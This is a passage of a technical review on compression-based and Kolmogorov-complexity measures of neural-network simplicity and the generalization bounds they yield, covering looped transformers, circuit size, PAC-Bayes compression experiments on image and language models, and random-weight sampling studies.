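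Shaw and colleagues' first construction is a simple code for programs, with each program represented as a transformer. When the learned input vectors hold a program z for the interpreter in the other weights, the code gives the whole set of weights a length of |z| bits, the length of z. Every other weight setting gets an infinite length, so weights from ordinary training would almost never have a finite one. Shaw and colleagues recognize that emulating a step-by-step machine wastes a transformer's capacity for parallel and numerical computation, and they recommend more flexible codes for which the emulation serves only as a worst case.

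One such code assumes that the weights cluster around a few values. Its prior is a mixture of several bell curves that groups of weights share. Each layer reuses the same weights, so a longer running time does not lengthen the message. Input vectors beyond the end of the program do not affect the output, so they can stay as uncertain as the prior and, by Hinton and van Camp's argument, add no bits to the message. This code has the same guarantee up to a constant, and gradient descent can, at least in principle, minimize its length.

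Where the program is stored affects the size of the network. With rounded weights, reused layers and a freely chosen number of input vectors, Shaw and colleagues get a length that differs from |z| by at most log₂ of the memory limit. Without these techniques, the length grows with the total number of weights. If they instead store the program in the layers' matrices, the number of weights grows with the square of |z|. The usual method of compressing a matrix, writing it as a product of two thin ones, does not help because the rank of these matrices grows with the program. Musat's matrix also has many entries, 6.3 million for a million bits, but its zeros add nothing to the norm.

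### Networks without loops and circuit size

The looped transformer and the shared layers both reuse their weights. A plain feedforward network uses each weight once per input, so its number of weights limits how many operations it can carry out. A function that takes a long time to compute then needs a large network, even if its program is short. Such a network is comparable to a Boolean circuit, a fixed arrangement of AND, OR and NOT gates. A network can copy a circuit with a few weights per gate. For example, a single unit that computes max(0, x + y − 1) acts as an AND gate on inputs of 0 and 1. Conversely, if the numbers involved have limited precision, a circuit can carry out a network's arithmetic with a number of gates roughly proportional to the network's number of non-zero weights. The size of the smallest network without loops is therefore roughly proportional to the size of the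 smallest circuit.

The parity function tests whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. One short program computes it for strings of every length, but a circuit for it must grow with the length of the string. For strings of 1,000 bits, the circuit needs at least 999 two-input gates because the answer depends on every bit, and listing the inputs of every gate takes more than 20,000 bits.

*PAC-learning gains of Turing machines over circuits and neural networks* (Pinon, Jungers and Delvenne, 2022) compares two idealized learners, each of which picks the shortest hypothesis that fits all its examples. One chooses among programs and the other among circuits, and the results for circuits carry over to networks that never repeat a weight. To learn parity, the program learner needs a bounded number of examples, however long the strings are. If the circuit learner has appreciably fewer examples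 than the string has bits, it picks a circuit too small to read every bit. Flipping an unread bit changes the parity but not the circuit's answer, so on random strings the circuit is right exactly half the time.

The gap can be far larger if programs have no time limit. Pinon and colleagues describe a short program that searches through all functions of n bits until it finds one that no short circuit approximates, and then computes that function. Learning this function takes a number of examples that grows as 2ⁿ/n with circuits, but only a constant number with programs. The search takes too long to run for more than a few bits. A fast program can't require an enormous circuit, because any program that finishes in t steps can be converted into a circuit whose size is at most proportional to t log t and to the size of the program.

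The gap between program length and circuit size is large for slow programs but poorly understood for fast ones. It is an open question whether a fast program can be shorter than the smallest equivalent circuit by much more than a factor of n, and Pinon and colleagues show that the question is hard to settle. If it can't, then P ≠ NP. Proving that it can by the standard argument from code lengths would show that some problem with a fast program needs circuits that grow distinctly faster than their input, which nobody has proved for any such problem.

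In *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, Jacot (2025) connects circuit size to weights that training might plausibly reach. He considers functions with real-valued outputs, which a circuit can only approximate, and asks how fast the size of the smallest circuit grows as the permitted error ε shrinks. If the size grows like ε^(−γ) with γ greater than 2, halving the error more than quadruples it. He calls this the "harder than Monte Carlo" regime, after the method of estimating an average from random samples, where halving the error takes four times as many samples.

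In this regime, he finds a bound on the difficulty of a function, which we can define as the constant in front of ε^(−γ), suitably rescaled. The difficulty of a sum of functions is at most a fixed multiple of the sum of their difficulties, however many functions one adds, which is not true of circuit size in general. Up to that multiple, difficulty is convex. Step-by-step optimization handles convex problems well because they have no poor local minima to get stuck in.

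Jacot studies residual networks, in which each layer adds its result to a running state. He measures their size by a weighted sum of the absolute weights, where a weight counts for more if the output is more sensitive to it. In a network of size R by this measure, one can delete all but about R²/ε² of the connections and change the output by no more than ε. The pruned network can then be converted into a small circuit. Conversely, given a series of circuits that approximate a function more and more closely, Jacot combines them into one residual network of limited size.

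The bounds in the two directions do not quite match. Converting a circuit to a network and back can square the number of gates, so a circuit of 1,000 gates might become one of a million, even before constants and logarithms. Jacot's measure also favours functions without sudden jumps, so it is a poor fit for a step function, which is trivial for a circuit. The measure depends on circuit size and smoothness, not on program length. Jacot accepts this and describes what is lost as small unless the best solution's running time is much greater than its description length. The gap between running time and description length is mild for parity and severe for a program that loops a billion times.

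### Writing repeated layers once

Counting weights is not the only way to measure a network without loops. If a program's loop becomes a long row of identical layers, a code can describe the layer once and say how often it occurs. Chatterjee and Sudijono (2026), in *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data*, use such a code. They define a small programming language with whole-number variables, addition, comparisons, simple if statements and for loops, and translate every program in it into a feedforward network. Each variable becomes a unit and each statement a few layers. To test whether a whole number x is zero, for instance, the network computes

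max(0, x + 1) + max(0, x − 1) − 2 max(0, x)

which is 1 when x is 0 and 0 for every other whole number. A for loop becomes B + 1 copies of the same block of layers, where B is a bound on the values of the variables. A flag switches the block off once the loop has run its course.

For a program with L statements and V variables, the code length of the network is at most proportional to L³V² ln B. This bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of copies, so the description length depends on the length of the program and hardly at all on its running time. The network itself can be enormous because of loops. Chatterjee and Sudijono's test for prime numbers has three nested loops, and one of its variables can reach N² for inputs up to N. For N = 1,000, the innermost block appears at least 10¹⁸ times, which makes the network too large to store uncompressed.

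A counting argument, which Pinon and colleagues also use, shows that a network with a short code that fits enough random examples will probably be accurate on new inputs. Fewer than 2^(s+1) functions have codes of at most s bits. A function that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs agrees with n random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. If n is at least (ln 2^(s+1) + ln(1/q))/ε, then with probability at least 1 − q, every function that has a code of at most s bits and fits all the examples is wrong on at most a fraction ε of inputs. With s = 1,000 bits and both ε and q at 1 per cent, that takes about 70,000 examples. If a program generates the labels, the network that computes that program fits them all, so the shortest network that fits them has a code no longer than that network's. The guarantee covers the shortest network even if it is quite different from the program's.

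For the primes up to N, Chatterjee and Sudijono conclude that the shortest fitting network misclassifies a new number with probability at most proportional to ln N divided by the number of examples. Only about one number in ln N is prime, so a network that always answers "not prime" would already do well. The bound improves on this only when the number of examples is much larger than (ln N)², which is about 53,000 for N = 10¹⁰⁰. The bound also has a hidden factor of L³V², which is in the tens of thousands for about nine statements (L) and ten variables (V). This raises the number of examples required, though it remains tiny next to 10¹⁰⁰. If a fraction ρ of the labels are corrupted, the shortest network that fits every label, including the wrong ones, has an error of order ρ plus a term that shrinks as the number of examples grows.

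### Finding the smallest network

Each of these theorems concerns a network that is a minimum over all weight settings, and often over all network sizes. None shows that training finds this network. Musat does not address training dynamics. Jacot hopes to prove that gradient descent converges to an approximately smallest circuit, but he still needs a measure of size that is convex, easy to differentiate and as closely tied to circuits as the current one. He notes that, for circuits in general, no known algorithm finds the smallest one much faster than trying them all.

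Shaw and colleagues tested how far training falls short, again on parity. They trained transformers to minimize either the ordinary loss or their mixture code, and tested them on strings longer than those in training. Every network answered all the training strings correctly. On the longer strings, where guessing gives about 50 per cent accuracy, networks that started from random weights reached 56.4 per cent with the ordinary loss and 60.4 per cent with the mixture code. The researchers also started one network from weights that a compiler had produced from a parity program. It got every longer string right, and its weights took about 870 bits under the mixture code, compared with 2.8 million bits for the network trained with the same code from random weights.

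The better network's description was therefore shorter by a factor of about 3,200, but the optimizer did not find that network. Shaw and colleagues examined the failure in a smaller network that only had to copy its input. The mixture of bell curves had merged into a single broad one, whereas their hand-built solution used several narrow peaks, which let weights be described in few bits. The two parity networks also compute different functions, since they disagree on longer strings. The 2.8 million bits are thus an upper bound on the complexity of the function the trained network computes, and nobody knows how few bits the weights for that function could take.

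## Experiments that prune, quantize and code trained weights

Ordinary training rarely produces the smallest network for a function, but researchers can compress a trained network and count the bits that remain. Given the architecture, this count is an upper bound on the complexity of the compressed network's function. If the count is small enough compared with the number of training examples, it also gives a guarantee about test error, which is why most researchers in this field have compressed networks.

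### From a count of networks to a bound on test error

Take one network h, fixed before anyone sees the data. Let R(h) be its error rate on new inputs and R̂(h) its error rate on n independent examples. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits the probability that the second is much lower than the first:

P(R(h) ≥ R̂(h) + t) ≤ e^(−2nt²)

Training breaks the assumption behind this, because it picks the network after looking at the examples and may pick one that fits them by luck. The remedy is to ask that the inequality hold for every network training could have picked. If the set H of these networks has |H| members, the probability that at least one of them violates it is at most |H| e^(−2nt²). Setting this equal to a small number δ and solving for t shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every network in H satisfies

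R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √((ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

H is finite because computers store weights with finite precision, but it is usually enormous. With 431,000 weights of 32 bits each and 60,000 examples, the square root is about 8.9, or 890 percentage points. Researchers call a bound vacuous if it is no better than the error rate of guessing.

A better bound comes from dividing δ unevenly. Network h gets the share δP(h), where the numbers P(h) add up to at most 1 and do not depend on the data. The derivation is otherwise the same, with ln(1/P(h)) in place of ln |H|. For a prefix code, the Kraft inequality permits the choice P(h) = 2^(−L(h)), so

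R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √((L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

The number of weights no longer appears, only the length of the code.

The MNIST collection of handwritten digits has 60,000 training images. Suppose a network trained on it has a code of 0.38 KB, which is L = 3,113 bits at 8,192 bits to the kilobyte. Then L ln 2 is 2,158, and the 95 per cent confidence level adds ln 20, or about 3. Dividing the sum by 120,000, twice the number of training images, gives 0.018, whose square root is 0.134. With 95 per cent confidence, the network's error on new digits is at most about 13 percentage points above its training error.

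Hoeffding's inequality gives a loose bound when errors are rare, because it allows for as much random variation as there would be if the network were wrong half the time. For a network with no training errors, the counting argument that Chatterjee and Sudijono use gives a bound of 3.6 per cent from the same 3,113 bits. A bound by Olivier Catoni covers the cases in between, and the image experiments below rely on it. It belongs to PAC-Bayes theory, in which a probability distribution Q over networks replaces the single network and the divergence of Q from P replaces L ln 2. Using the divergence gives the same saving that Hinton and van Camp obtained by letting some weights be imprecise. The guarantee then applies to the average error of networks drawn from Q.

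### Pruning, quantization and noise

In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy obtained an error bound of 16.1 per cent on a two-class version of MNIST, but they had to retrain the network to minimize the bound. Arora and colleagues (2018) measured how stable a network is under noise, proved that a stable network has a simpler one nearby that performs almost as well, and used the simpler network's code length to bound its error. Their bounds were still vacuous on MNIST.

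In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018) used standard engineering tools to obtain non-vacuous bounds. They compressed LeNet-5, an early image network with 431,000 weights, by pruning 98.5 per cent of the weights (setting them to zero) and rounding the rest to 16 values. The compressed network took 8.1 KiB, or about 66,000 bits. Only about 26,000 of those bits hold the values of the remaining weights, and most of the others record their positions.

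The researchers then added random noise to each surviving weight, with a standard deviation of 5 per cent of the range of weights in its filter. Accuracy hardly changed, so the exact values carried information the network did not need. Subtracting this information reduced the effective size to 6.23 KiB and gave an error bound of 46 per cent, compared with a 90 per cent error rate for random guessing among ten digits.

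The same method gave the first non-vacuous bound for ImageNet, a set of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. MobileNet, a small network, was compressed to 350 KiB, or about 2.4 bits per training image, and misclassified 35 per cent of those images. The simple square-root formula then bounds the error at more than 120 per cent. Catoni's bound is 96.5 per cent, while random guessing has an error of 99.9 per cent. Zhou and colleagues calculated that a network with 90 per cent training accuracy and 70 per cent test accuracy would get a sharp bound if it were compressed to 30 KiB.

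### Training in a random subspace

Pruning starts from a finished network. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, instead made the network compressible from the start by training it in a random subspace, a technique that Li and colleagues had introduced in 2018 to measure how hard a task is. All D weights depend on a much shorter list w of d trainable numbers:

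θ = θ₀ + Pw

Here θ₀ is the random initialization and P is a fixed random matrix with D rows and d columns. A random seed generates both, so a receiver who knows the seed needs only w. Ordinary gradient descent updates w rather than θ.

For a million weights and d = 10,000, a full matrix P would have 10 billion entries. Lotfi and colleagues instead build P from two random matrices of 1,000 rows and 100 columns each, which hold 200,000 numbers in total, and find that networks train just as well.

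They then round w to a few levels. The levels need not be evenly spaced, and training adjusts them together with w. (Rounding has no useful gradient, so the method computes the gradient for w as though no rounding had taken place.) Finally, an arithmetic coder exploits the fact that some levels occur more often than others. If H(p) is the entropy of the levels in bits and there are ℓ of them, the code takes at most

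⌈d × H(p)⌉ + ℓ × (16 + ⌈log₂ d⌉) + 2 bits

where the middle term describes the levels and their frequencies. The best MNIST network has d = 1,000 and seven levels. Seven levels have an entropy of at most 2.81 bits, so the formula gives at most about 3,000 bits, close to the 0.38 KB that Lotfi and colleagues report.

The bound also includes the bits needed to specify the chosen settings. The full search grid has 18 values of d, four learning rates, five numbers of levels and two ways of initializing them, or 720 combinations. Telling the receiver which one gave the best bound takes ten bits.

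| Data set | Error from guessing | Zhou and colleagues: code size and bound | Lotfi and colleagues: code size and bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90% | 6.23 KB, 46% | 0.38 KB, 11.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | bound of 100% | 1.2 KB, 58.2% |
| ImageNet | 99.9% | 358 KB, 96.5% | 46.3 KB, 93.5% |

CIFAR-10 consists of small photographs in ten classes. The 358 KB for ImageNet is the same size as the earlier 350 KiB, expressed in units of 1,000 bytes. The new ImageNet bound is 94.1 per cent in the text of the 2022 paper but 93.5 per cent in its tables.

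Most of the improvement comes from the subspace. When Lotfi and colleagues replaced it with pruning and kept the other steps, the MNIST code grew to 6.5 KB and the bound rose to 47.9 per cent. On CIFAR-10 they could prune only about half of the weights before accuracy fell significantly. The code took 57.8 KB, and the bound was 100 per cent.

The networks behind these bounds are less accurate than the ones people use. Lotfi and colleagues pick the value of d that gives the lowest bound, and a network with a small d doesn't fit all of the training data. Solving Catoni's bound for the training error, using the reported sizes and bounds, gives about 4 per cent on MNIST, a third on CIFAR-10 and nearly three quarters on ImageNet. The ImageNet code is close to the 30 KiB that Zhou and colleagues had hoped for, but its network gets most of its training images wrong.

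The code exactly describes the network that training produces in the subspace, so its length bounds the complexity of the function on every possible input, given the seed and the architecture. About 3,100 bits, in addition to those two and a generic decoder, are enough to describe a function that recognizes most handwritten digits.

Lotfi and colleagues also tested whether trained networks are compressible because ordinary training estimates each gradient from a small random batch of examples. Using the full training set for each gradient gave a best MNIST bound of 11.2 per cent, compared with 11.55 per cent for small batches, and a bound of 75.3 per cent for a larger CIFAR-10 network, compared with 74.7 per cent. Random batches are therefore not necessary for finding compressible solutions, at least within a subspace.

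### Shuffled pixels and shuffled labels

If short codes for trained weights reflect regularities in the data, destroying those regularities should lengthen the codes. Lotfi and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with two networks of about 500,000 weights each. One was convolutional, so it applied the same small filters at every position in the image. The other was fully connected, and its architecture did not encode which pixels are neighbours.

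On normal images, the convolutional network had a shorter code and a better bound than the fully connected network. After the researchers shuffled the pixels, the convolutional network became much less compressible and its bound was worse than that of the fully connected network, whose result did not decline. The convolutional network's advantage therefore came from the match between its architecture and the images. Similarly, a network with built-in rotational symmetry was more compressible than an ordinary one of equal size on rotated digits, but not on upright ones.

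Shuffling the labels removes all connection between images and classes. A network with enough weights can still memorize the shuffled labels, but every bound was then 100 per cent, whatever the dimension of the subspace. A better compressor would not have helped. A function that returns the assigned label for each of the 50,000 training images describes those labels to anyone who has the images. Random labels from ten classes contain 50,000 × log₂ 10, or about 166,000 bits (20.3 KB), and almost no set of them has an appreciably shorter description, so the function has a complexity of nearly 166,000 bits or more. For a network without training errors, this length gives a bound of 1 − 2^(−166,096/50,000), which is exactly 90 per cent, the error rate of guessing.

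The lower bound in this argument holds for every code, so it applies to the function as well as the weights. Such results are rare, and this one needs labels known to be random. With the real CIFAR-10 labels, however, the best network and a list of corrections to its predictions together take 8.6 KB, less than half the 20.3 KB that the plain labels take.

Zhou and colleagues had found a weaker form of the same effect with pruning. They trained a 56-layer network on CIFAR-10 with various fractions of the labels randomized, and it always reached 100 per cent training accuracy. They could then remove half of the weights with almost no loss of accuracy, even when all the labels were random. When they pruned further, the networks trained on more random labels deteriorated faster. Moderate pruning therefore could not be used to distinguish a network that had learned a simple function from one that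 had memorized its labels.

### Language models

A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. Its usual score is the average of −log₂ p over the tokens, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. OpenAI's GPT-2 models have a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so guessing uniformly scores 15.62 bits per token.

Two things stand in the way of the bound. First, the score has no upper limit, since a model may give the right token a probability of nearly zero, while Hoeffding's inequality needs losses within a fixed range. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, therefore mix the model's prediction with a uniform guess:

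p = (1 − α) p_model + α/V

where V is the size of the vocabulary. The loss then lies in a range of width Δ = log₂(1 + (1 − α)V/α), and the square root in the bound is multiplied by Δ. For GPT-2 and α = 0.1, Δ is 18.8 bits. A larger α narrows the range but worsens the predictions, so the researchers try several values and pay for the choice in the code.

The second obstacle is that the tokens in a text are not independent. Treating each document as one example solves this, but it leaves far fewer examples than tokens, so the code must be extremely short. The researchers shorten it by combining the random subspace with low-rank adaptation, which represents the change in a large weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. The short list w generates the entries of the thin matrices.

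For a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights, the resulting bound is 12.12 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for guessing. The same method gave bounds of about 12 bits for models of up to 849 million weights, the first non-vacuous bounds for language models of any size. The compressed 124-million-weight model predicts held-out text worse than a normally trained one (10.53 bits against 4.35) and often writes ungrammatical sentences. But when the researchers trained the model normally and only quantized and coded the result, the bound was 70.76 bits.

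They also repeated the shuffling experiment with the tokens scrambled within each training sequence. The bounds got worse, and the bound on the error of the model's first guess became vacuous. The bounds on bits per token and on how often the right token is missing from the top 100 guesses remained non-vacuous, presumably because the subject of a text can still be inferred from its scrambled tokens.

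In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) derived a bound that counts tokens instead of documents. It uses the difference between each token's expected loss, given the preceding text, and its actual loss. This difference averages zero once the preceding text is fixed, even though the tokens depend on one another. Azuma's inequality gives sums of such differences the same exponential limit that Hoeffding's inequality gives for independent examples. The n in the bound is therefore the number of tokens, which is 9 billion for OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and 1.2 trillion for the Amber data set.

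With so many examples, the code can be much longer, and no special training is necessary. The researchers took published versions of Meta's LLaMA2 models, which write fluent text, with weights that others had already quantized to about two bits. They compressed the files with gzip and used the compressed sizes to compute the bound. On Amber, where guessing scores 14.97 bits per token, the bound is 4.28 bits for the model with 7 billion weights and 6.14 for the one with 70 billion. (The main table gives 6.39 for the larger model, which matches the figure in the full results for the version fine-tuned for chat.)

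However, the guarantee covers only the average loss if one kept every context in the training text and drew a new next token for each. A table of the correct next-token probabilities for only the training contexts would achieve the best possible average loss but be useless on any other text. Lotfi and colleagues answer that the next token is usually quite uncertain even when the context is fixed, and that the measure tracks performance on other tasks. For GPT-2 models, an estimate of the measure has a correlation of 97.9 per cent with accuracy on other tasks and 99.1 per cent with perplexity. Those correlations are based on only four models and use the estimate, not the bound. Among three GPT-2 models, the bound rises with size from 7.61 to 10.47 bits, although larger GPT-2 models do better on the other tasks.

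The bounds are still better than a simple table can achieve. Markov chains, which predict a token from counts of the few tokens before it, reach a bound of 10.5 bits at best on OpenWebText, because their tables grow quickly as the context gets longer. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained GPT-2 models on sequences of whole numbers, some generated by short arithmetic programs and some random. As they rounded the weights more coarsely, the models lost the ability to reproduce the random sequences far sooner than the patterned ones.

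### Network size and the length of the code

The error bounds in these experiments mostly do not improve as networks get larger. A bound that explains generalization should, because larger networks usually predict better when trained on the same data. When Lotfi and colleagues widened their CIFAR-10 network, its code grew, though more slowly than the number of weights. The best bound came from a network with slightly more weights than training examples. The combined length of the network's code and the corrections to its labels was lowest for larger networks, so minimizing description length selects a larger network than minimizing the error bound.

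At two bits a weight, the 70-billion-weight LLaMA2 model takes 140 billion bits. Over 1.2 trillion tokens, the square-root term then adds about 20 percentage points to the bound on how often the model's first guess is wrong, compared with about 6 points for the 7-billion-weight model. The larger model predicts better, but not by enough to make up the difference, so its bound is worse.

In the document-level experiments, the bound on bits per token stays between 11.95 and 12.12 for models with 124 to 849 million weights, with no steady trend. In a sweep over smaller sizes, bounds on classification error were consistently best for small models. Lotfi and colleagues nonetheless concluded that larger models are more compressible and have better bounds. They searched fewer settings for the largest models, so those bounds may be looser than necessary.

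One can also increase the training data with the size of the network, as developers normally do. At a typical ratio of 20 training tokens per weight, four-bit weights take up 0.2 bits per token at any scale, so the penalty stays constant while the training loss falls. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) studies this case and notes that document-level bounds require more than 100-fold compression, which severely degrades the model.

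In the strongest recent result, *Requential Coding* (2026) compares models of various sizes after one pass over the same 2 billion tokens and reports bounds that improve with model size, as the true test loss does. Even idealized quantization that loses no accuracy is competitive with these bounds only for small models that have trained for too long. Earlier work suggested the same trend by using the length of a prequential code in the bound, but this was not rigorous because a prequential code describes the data, not the trained network. The new code does describe a network, though that network is a student trained on generated data. If the result holds up, code length grew with network size because of a flaw in quantization, not because of the functions that larger networks learn.

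### Priors that have seen the data

Lotfi and colleagues also obtain much lower error bounds than those in the table above: 1.4 per cent on MNIST, 16.6 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 40.9 per cent on ImageNet. They train a network normally on part of the data, use its weights in place of the random initialization θ₀, and compute the bound on the remaining examples. The bound is still valid because the prior does not depend on those examples.

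The best of these bounds all have d = 0, meaning the network did not change after the first stage. The code for the change is therefore empty, and the bound is an ordinary validation error plus a small allowance for sampling. For CIFAR-10, with 10,000 images held out, the allowance is about 1.2 percentage points. The bound shows that the network works on new images but does not measure its complexity, because all the learning took place in the first stage, which the code length does not include.

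Starting from a network trained on different data is an intermediate case. Starting from an ImageNet network lowers the CIFAR-10 bound from 58.2 to 35.1 per cent and the code length from 1.2 to 1.0 KB. The code length measures what the network had to learn about CIFAR-10 beyond what it had learned from ImageNet, and the complexity of the starting network remains unknown.

### Compressed networks and ordinary ones

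*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) objects that a bound for a compressed network need not hold for the original. If the two networks disagree on a fraction q of inputs, the original's error is at most the compressed network's error plus q. This helps when q is small. But suppose the CIFAR-10 subspace network with the 58.2 per cent bound gets a third of new images wrong, as it seems to on the training images, and an ordinary network gets 5 per cent wrong. The two then disagree on at least 28 per cent of images, so the bound for the ordinary network is no lower than 86 per cent, close to the 90 per cent error of random guessing. The subspace network was also trained separately, so it is not a compressed copy of the ordinary one.

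*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) bridges this gap for a language model and a simpler surrogate with a theorem that bounds the model's loss by the sum of the surrogate's loss, the measured difference between the two and several correction terms. With 10,000 samples and 95 per cent confidence, the correction for measuring the difference is about 1.5 per cent of the largest possible loss. A theorem like this can transfer a guarantee about error but not a bound on complexity, because two models with equal average loss may give different answers on many inputs.

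A long code is even less informative about the function. Lotfi and colleagues do not claim that a network which generalizes must be compressible, and they doubt that their own codes are near the theoretical limit. A compressor can also miss a much shorter code. The weights θ of their MNIST network take 0.38 KB when the seed is known. Each weight is a random starting value plus a random combination of the numbers in w, so hardly any are zero and few repeat. Without the seed, a pruning program would find little to remove, and a general-purpose compressor would leave most of the file as it was.

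## Experiments that draw weights at random and record the function

Instead of compressing the weights of one network, a researcher can draw weights at random many times and count how often each function comes up. Let P(f) be the probability that a random draw computes f, given an architecture A and a sampling rule D, such as independent weights from a bell curve of a stated width. A function with a high P(f) has a short description, even though the weights behind it are random numbers that no code can shorten:

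K(f) ≤ −log₂ P(f) + K(A, D) + c

### From a probability to a code

Suppose the weights have finite precision and the function has finitely many inputs. A program that contains the architecture A and the weight distribution D can go through every possible weight setting, compute its table of outputs, and add up the probabilities of all settings that give the same table. The total for each function f is P(f). The program then assigns f a codeword of −log₂ P(f) bits, rounded up, which the Kraft inequality allows. The program and the codeword together describe f. The program would take far too long to run for a real network, but this doesn't affect the Kolmogorov complexity K, which depends only on the length of the description.

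In a more practical code, the sender and receiver share a random number generator. The sender draws weights until a draw computes f, then sends the index of that draw. If f comes up once in a million draws, the index is about a million on average, which takes about 20 bits to write down, plus a few more to mark where it ends.

A function with seven yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output can be described by listing its outputs for all 128 input combinations, which takes 128 bits. If the true probability of drawing that function is one in a million, it can instead be described in about 20 bits. This saves bits only if the receiver already has the architecture and the sampling rule, since a program for those would take thousands of bits. The comparison is still fair, because neither depends on which function the sender wants to describe.

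The weights still take as many bits to write down as before. A network with seven inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one output has 2,001 weights, counting biases. If each weight is a random choice among 2¹⁶ values, a draw uses 32,016 random bits. A function with a probability of one in a million has about 2^31,996 weight settings, many of which differ only by the symmetries and idle units described earlier. So about 20 of the 32,016 bits identify the function, and the other 31,996 or so only record which of its settings came up. By the counting argument for strings, fewer than one in a thousand of those settings has a code shorter than 31,986 bits.

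For most random draws, −log₂ P(f) is also nearly a lower bound on the complexity of f, which is the length K of its shortest program given A and D. If K is at least ten bits less than −log₂ P(f), then P(f) is at most 2^(−10) × 2^(−K). By the Kraft inequality, the terms 2^(−K) sum to at most 1 over all functions, so the probability of drawing any such function is at most 2^(−10). At least 99.9 per cent of draws therefore produce a function whose complexity is within about ten bits of −log₂ P(f), apart from the constant. Hardly any other method in this field bounds a function's complexity from below. But the guarantee covers only random draws, and a function picked by hand or produced by training may have both a tiny P(f) and a short program.

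### Ten billion draws of a small network

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, ran this experiment on the network with 2,001 weights. The parameter-function map takes each setting of the weights to the function the network then computes. This network can express almost all of the 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) functions of seven inputs. The researchers drew its weights from bell curves and uniform distributions of several widths, 10 billion times for one distribution and 10 million times for each of the others.

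If all functions were equally likely, the chance of seeing any function twice in 10 billion draws would be less than one in 10¹⁸. In fact, some functions came up very often. When the researchers ranked the functions by frequency, the probability of the function at rank r closely followed

P(r) = 1 / (r × ln 2¹²⁸) = 1 / (88.7 r)

The formula is a form of Zipf's law, which also describes word frequencies, and here it has no adjustable constants. It predicts that the most common function has a probability of 1.1 per cent and a code of about 6.5 bits. It also predicts that about 11,000 functions each have a probability of at least one in a million. In the experiments, the choice of distribution for the weights made very little difference.

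Valle Pérez and colleagues estimate that P(f) ranges over 39 orders of magnitude. Ten billion draws are enough to measure about eight of these, and the rest are extrapolated. If the law held over the whole range, nearly four draws in five would produce a function with a probability below 10^(−10), too rare to measure with this many draws. Each twofold range of probability would account for the same share of draws, so the average code length would be about 70 bits. A typical random network would then compute a function that has some pattern but is not trivial, with a description a little over half as long as its table.

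Counting also overstates the probability of rare functions. If all functions were equally likely, 100 million draws would almost certainly produce 100 million different functions, each with a measured frequency of 10^(−8). That frequency implies a code length of 27 bits for each function, but the correct length is 128 bits. The researchers therefore omit functions they saw only once from their plots of probability against complexity.

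### Lempel-Ziv complexity in place of K

Testing whether the common functions are simple requires a measure of simplicity that is not derived from P(f). Valle Pérez and colleagues use Lempel-Ziv complexity, which comes from a family of compression algorithms. They write a function's 128 outputs as a string and cut it into phrases, starting a new phrase whenever the current one no longer repeats earlier text. They count the phrases in the string and in its reverse, then multiply the average count by log₂ 128 = 7. A string of all zeros or all ones scores 7.

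In a sample of 100 million draws, every function with a high probability had a low score. The probabilities stayed below a bound of the form

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(f) + b)

where K̃ is the score and a and b depend on the network but not on the function. The researchers take this bound from earlier work by Dingle, Camargo and Louis, who tested it on maps as different as the folding of RNA and a formula for option prices. With a = 1 and the true K in place of K̃, it is the coding inequality rearranged. The coding inequality is a theorem, but the version with a stand-in needs an assumption that the network does not mainly produce pseudorandom outputs, which look complex to a compressor but have short programs. They call this the least understood of their conditions. Their evidence for it is that no function had both a high probability and a high score. Since any function with a high probability must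 have a low K, such a function would have exposed a pattern that the compressor missed. For functions too rare to appear in the sample, the test gives no information.

Other stand-ins fail in more obvious ways. The share of ones in the table, for instance, is the same for 101010… as for a random string with equally many ones and zeros. Lempel-Ziv complexity correctly rates 101010… as simple but would wrongly rate the digits of π as complex. The researchers also found that networks can learn some functions with the maximum Lempel-Ziv score better than chance when those functions come from randomly drawn networks, but do no better than chance on truly random functions. They take this as a sign that the bias follows a stronger notion of simplicity than Lempel-Ziv complexity can measure.

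P(f) has no explicit term for the number of weights. Lotfi and colleagues' codes grew longer as they widened a network, but a function's probability need not fall when a network has more units. The extra weight settings may compute the same functions in the same proportions. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that P(f) should change little once a network can express every function. However, they found that going from no hidden layers to two produced more complex functions, and that adding further layers moved the distribution back towards simple ones.

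### Probabilities too small to count

No sample is large enough to estimate the probabilities of functions on real images, so Valle Pérez and colleagues calculate them from a known property of very wide networks. When such a network's weights are drawn independently at random, its outputs for any fixed list of inputs follow a joint bell curve, called a Gaussian process, whose shape depends only on the architecture and the sampling rule. The calculation agreed closely with the results of 10 million random draws of an actual network's weights, tested on ten handwritten digits.

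P(U) is the probability that random weights label an entire training set correctly, and −log₂ P(U) is a code length for the labels. The researchers divided ten classes into two groups of five and took 10,000 training images, so the uncompressed labels take 10,000 bits. They report bounds on test error that depend on P(U). Solving these bounds for P(U) at 95 per cent confidence gives the following approximate code lengths.

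| Images and network | Test error | Error bound | Implied code for the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 2.3% | 13.4% | 2,100 bits |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 32.0% | 48.5% | 9,600 bits |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 34.1% | 51.8% | 10,500 bits |

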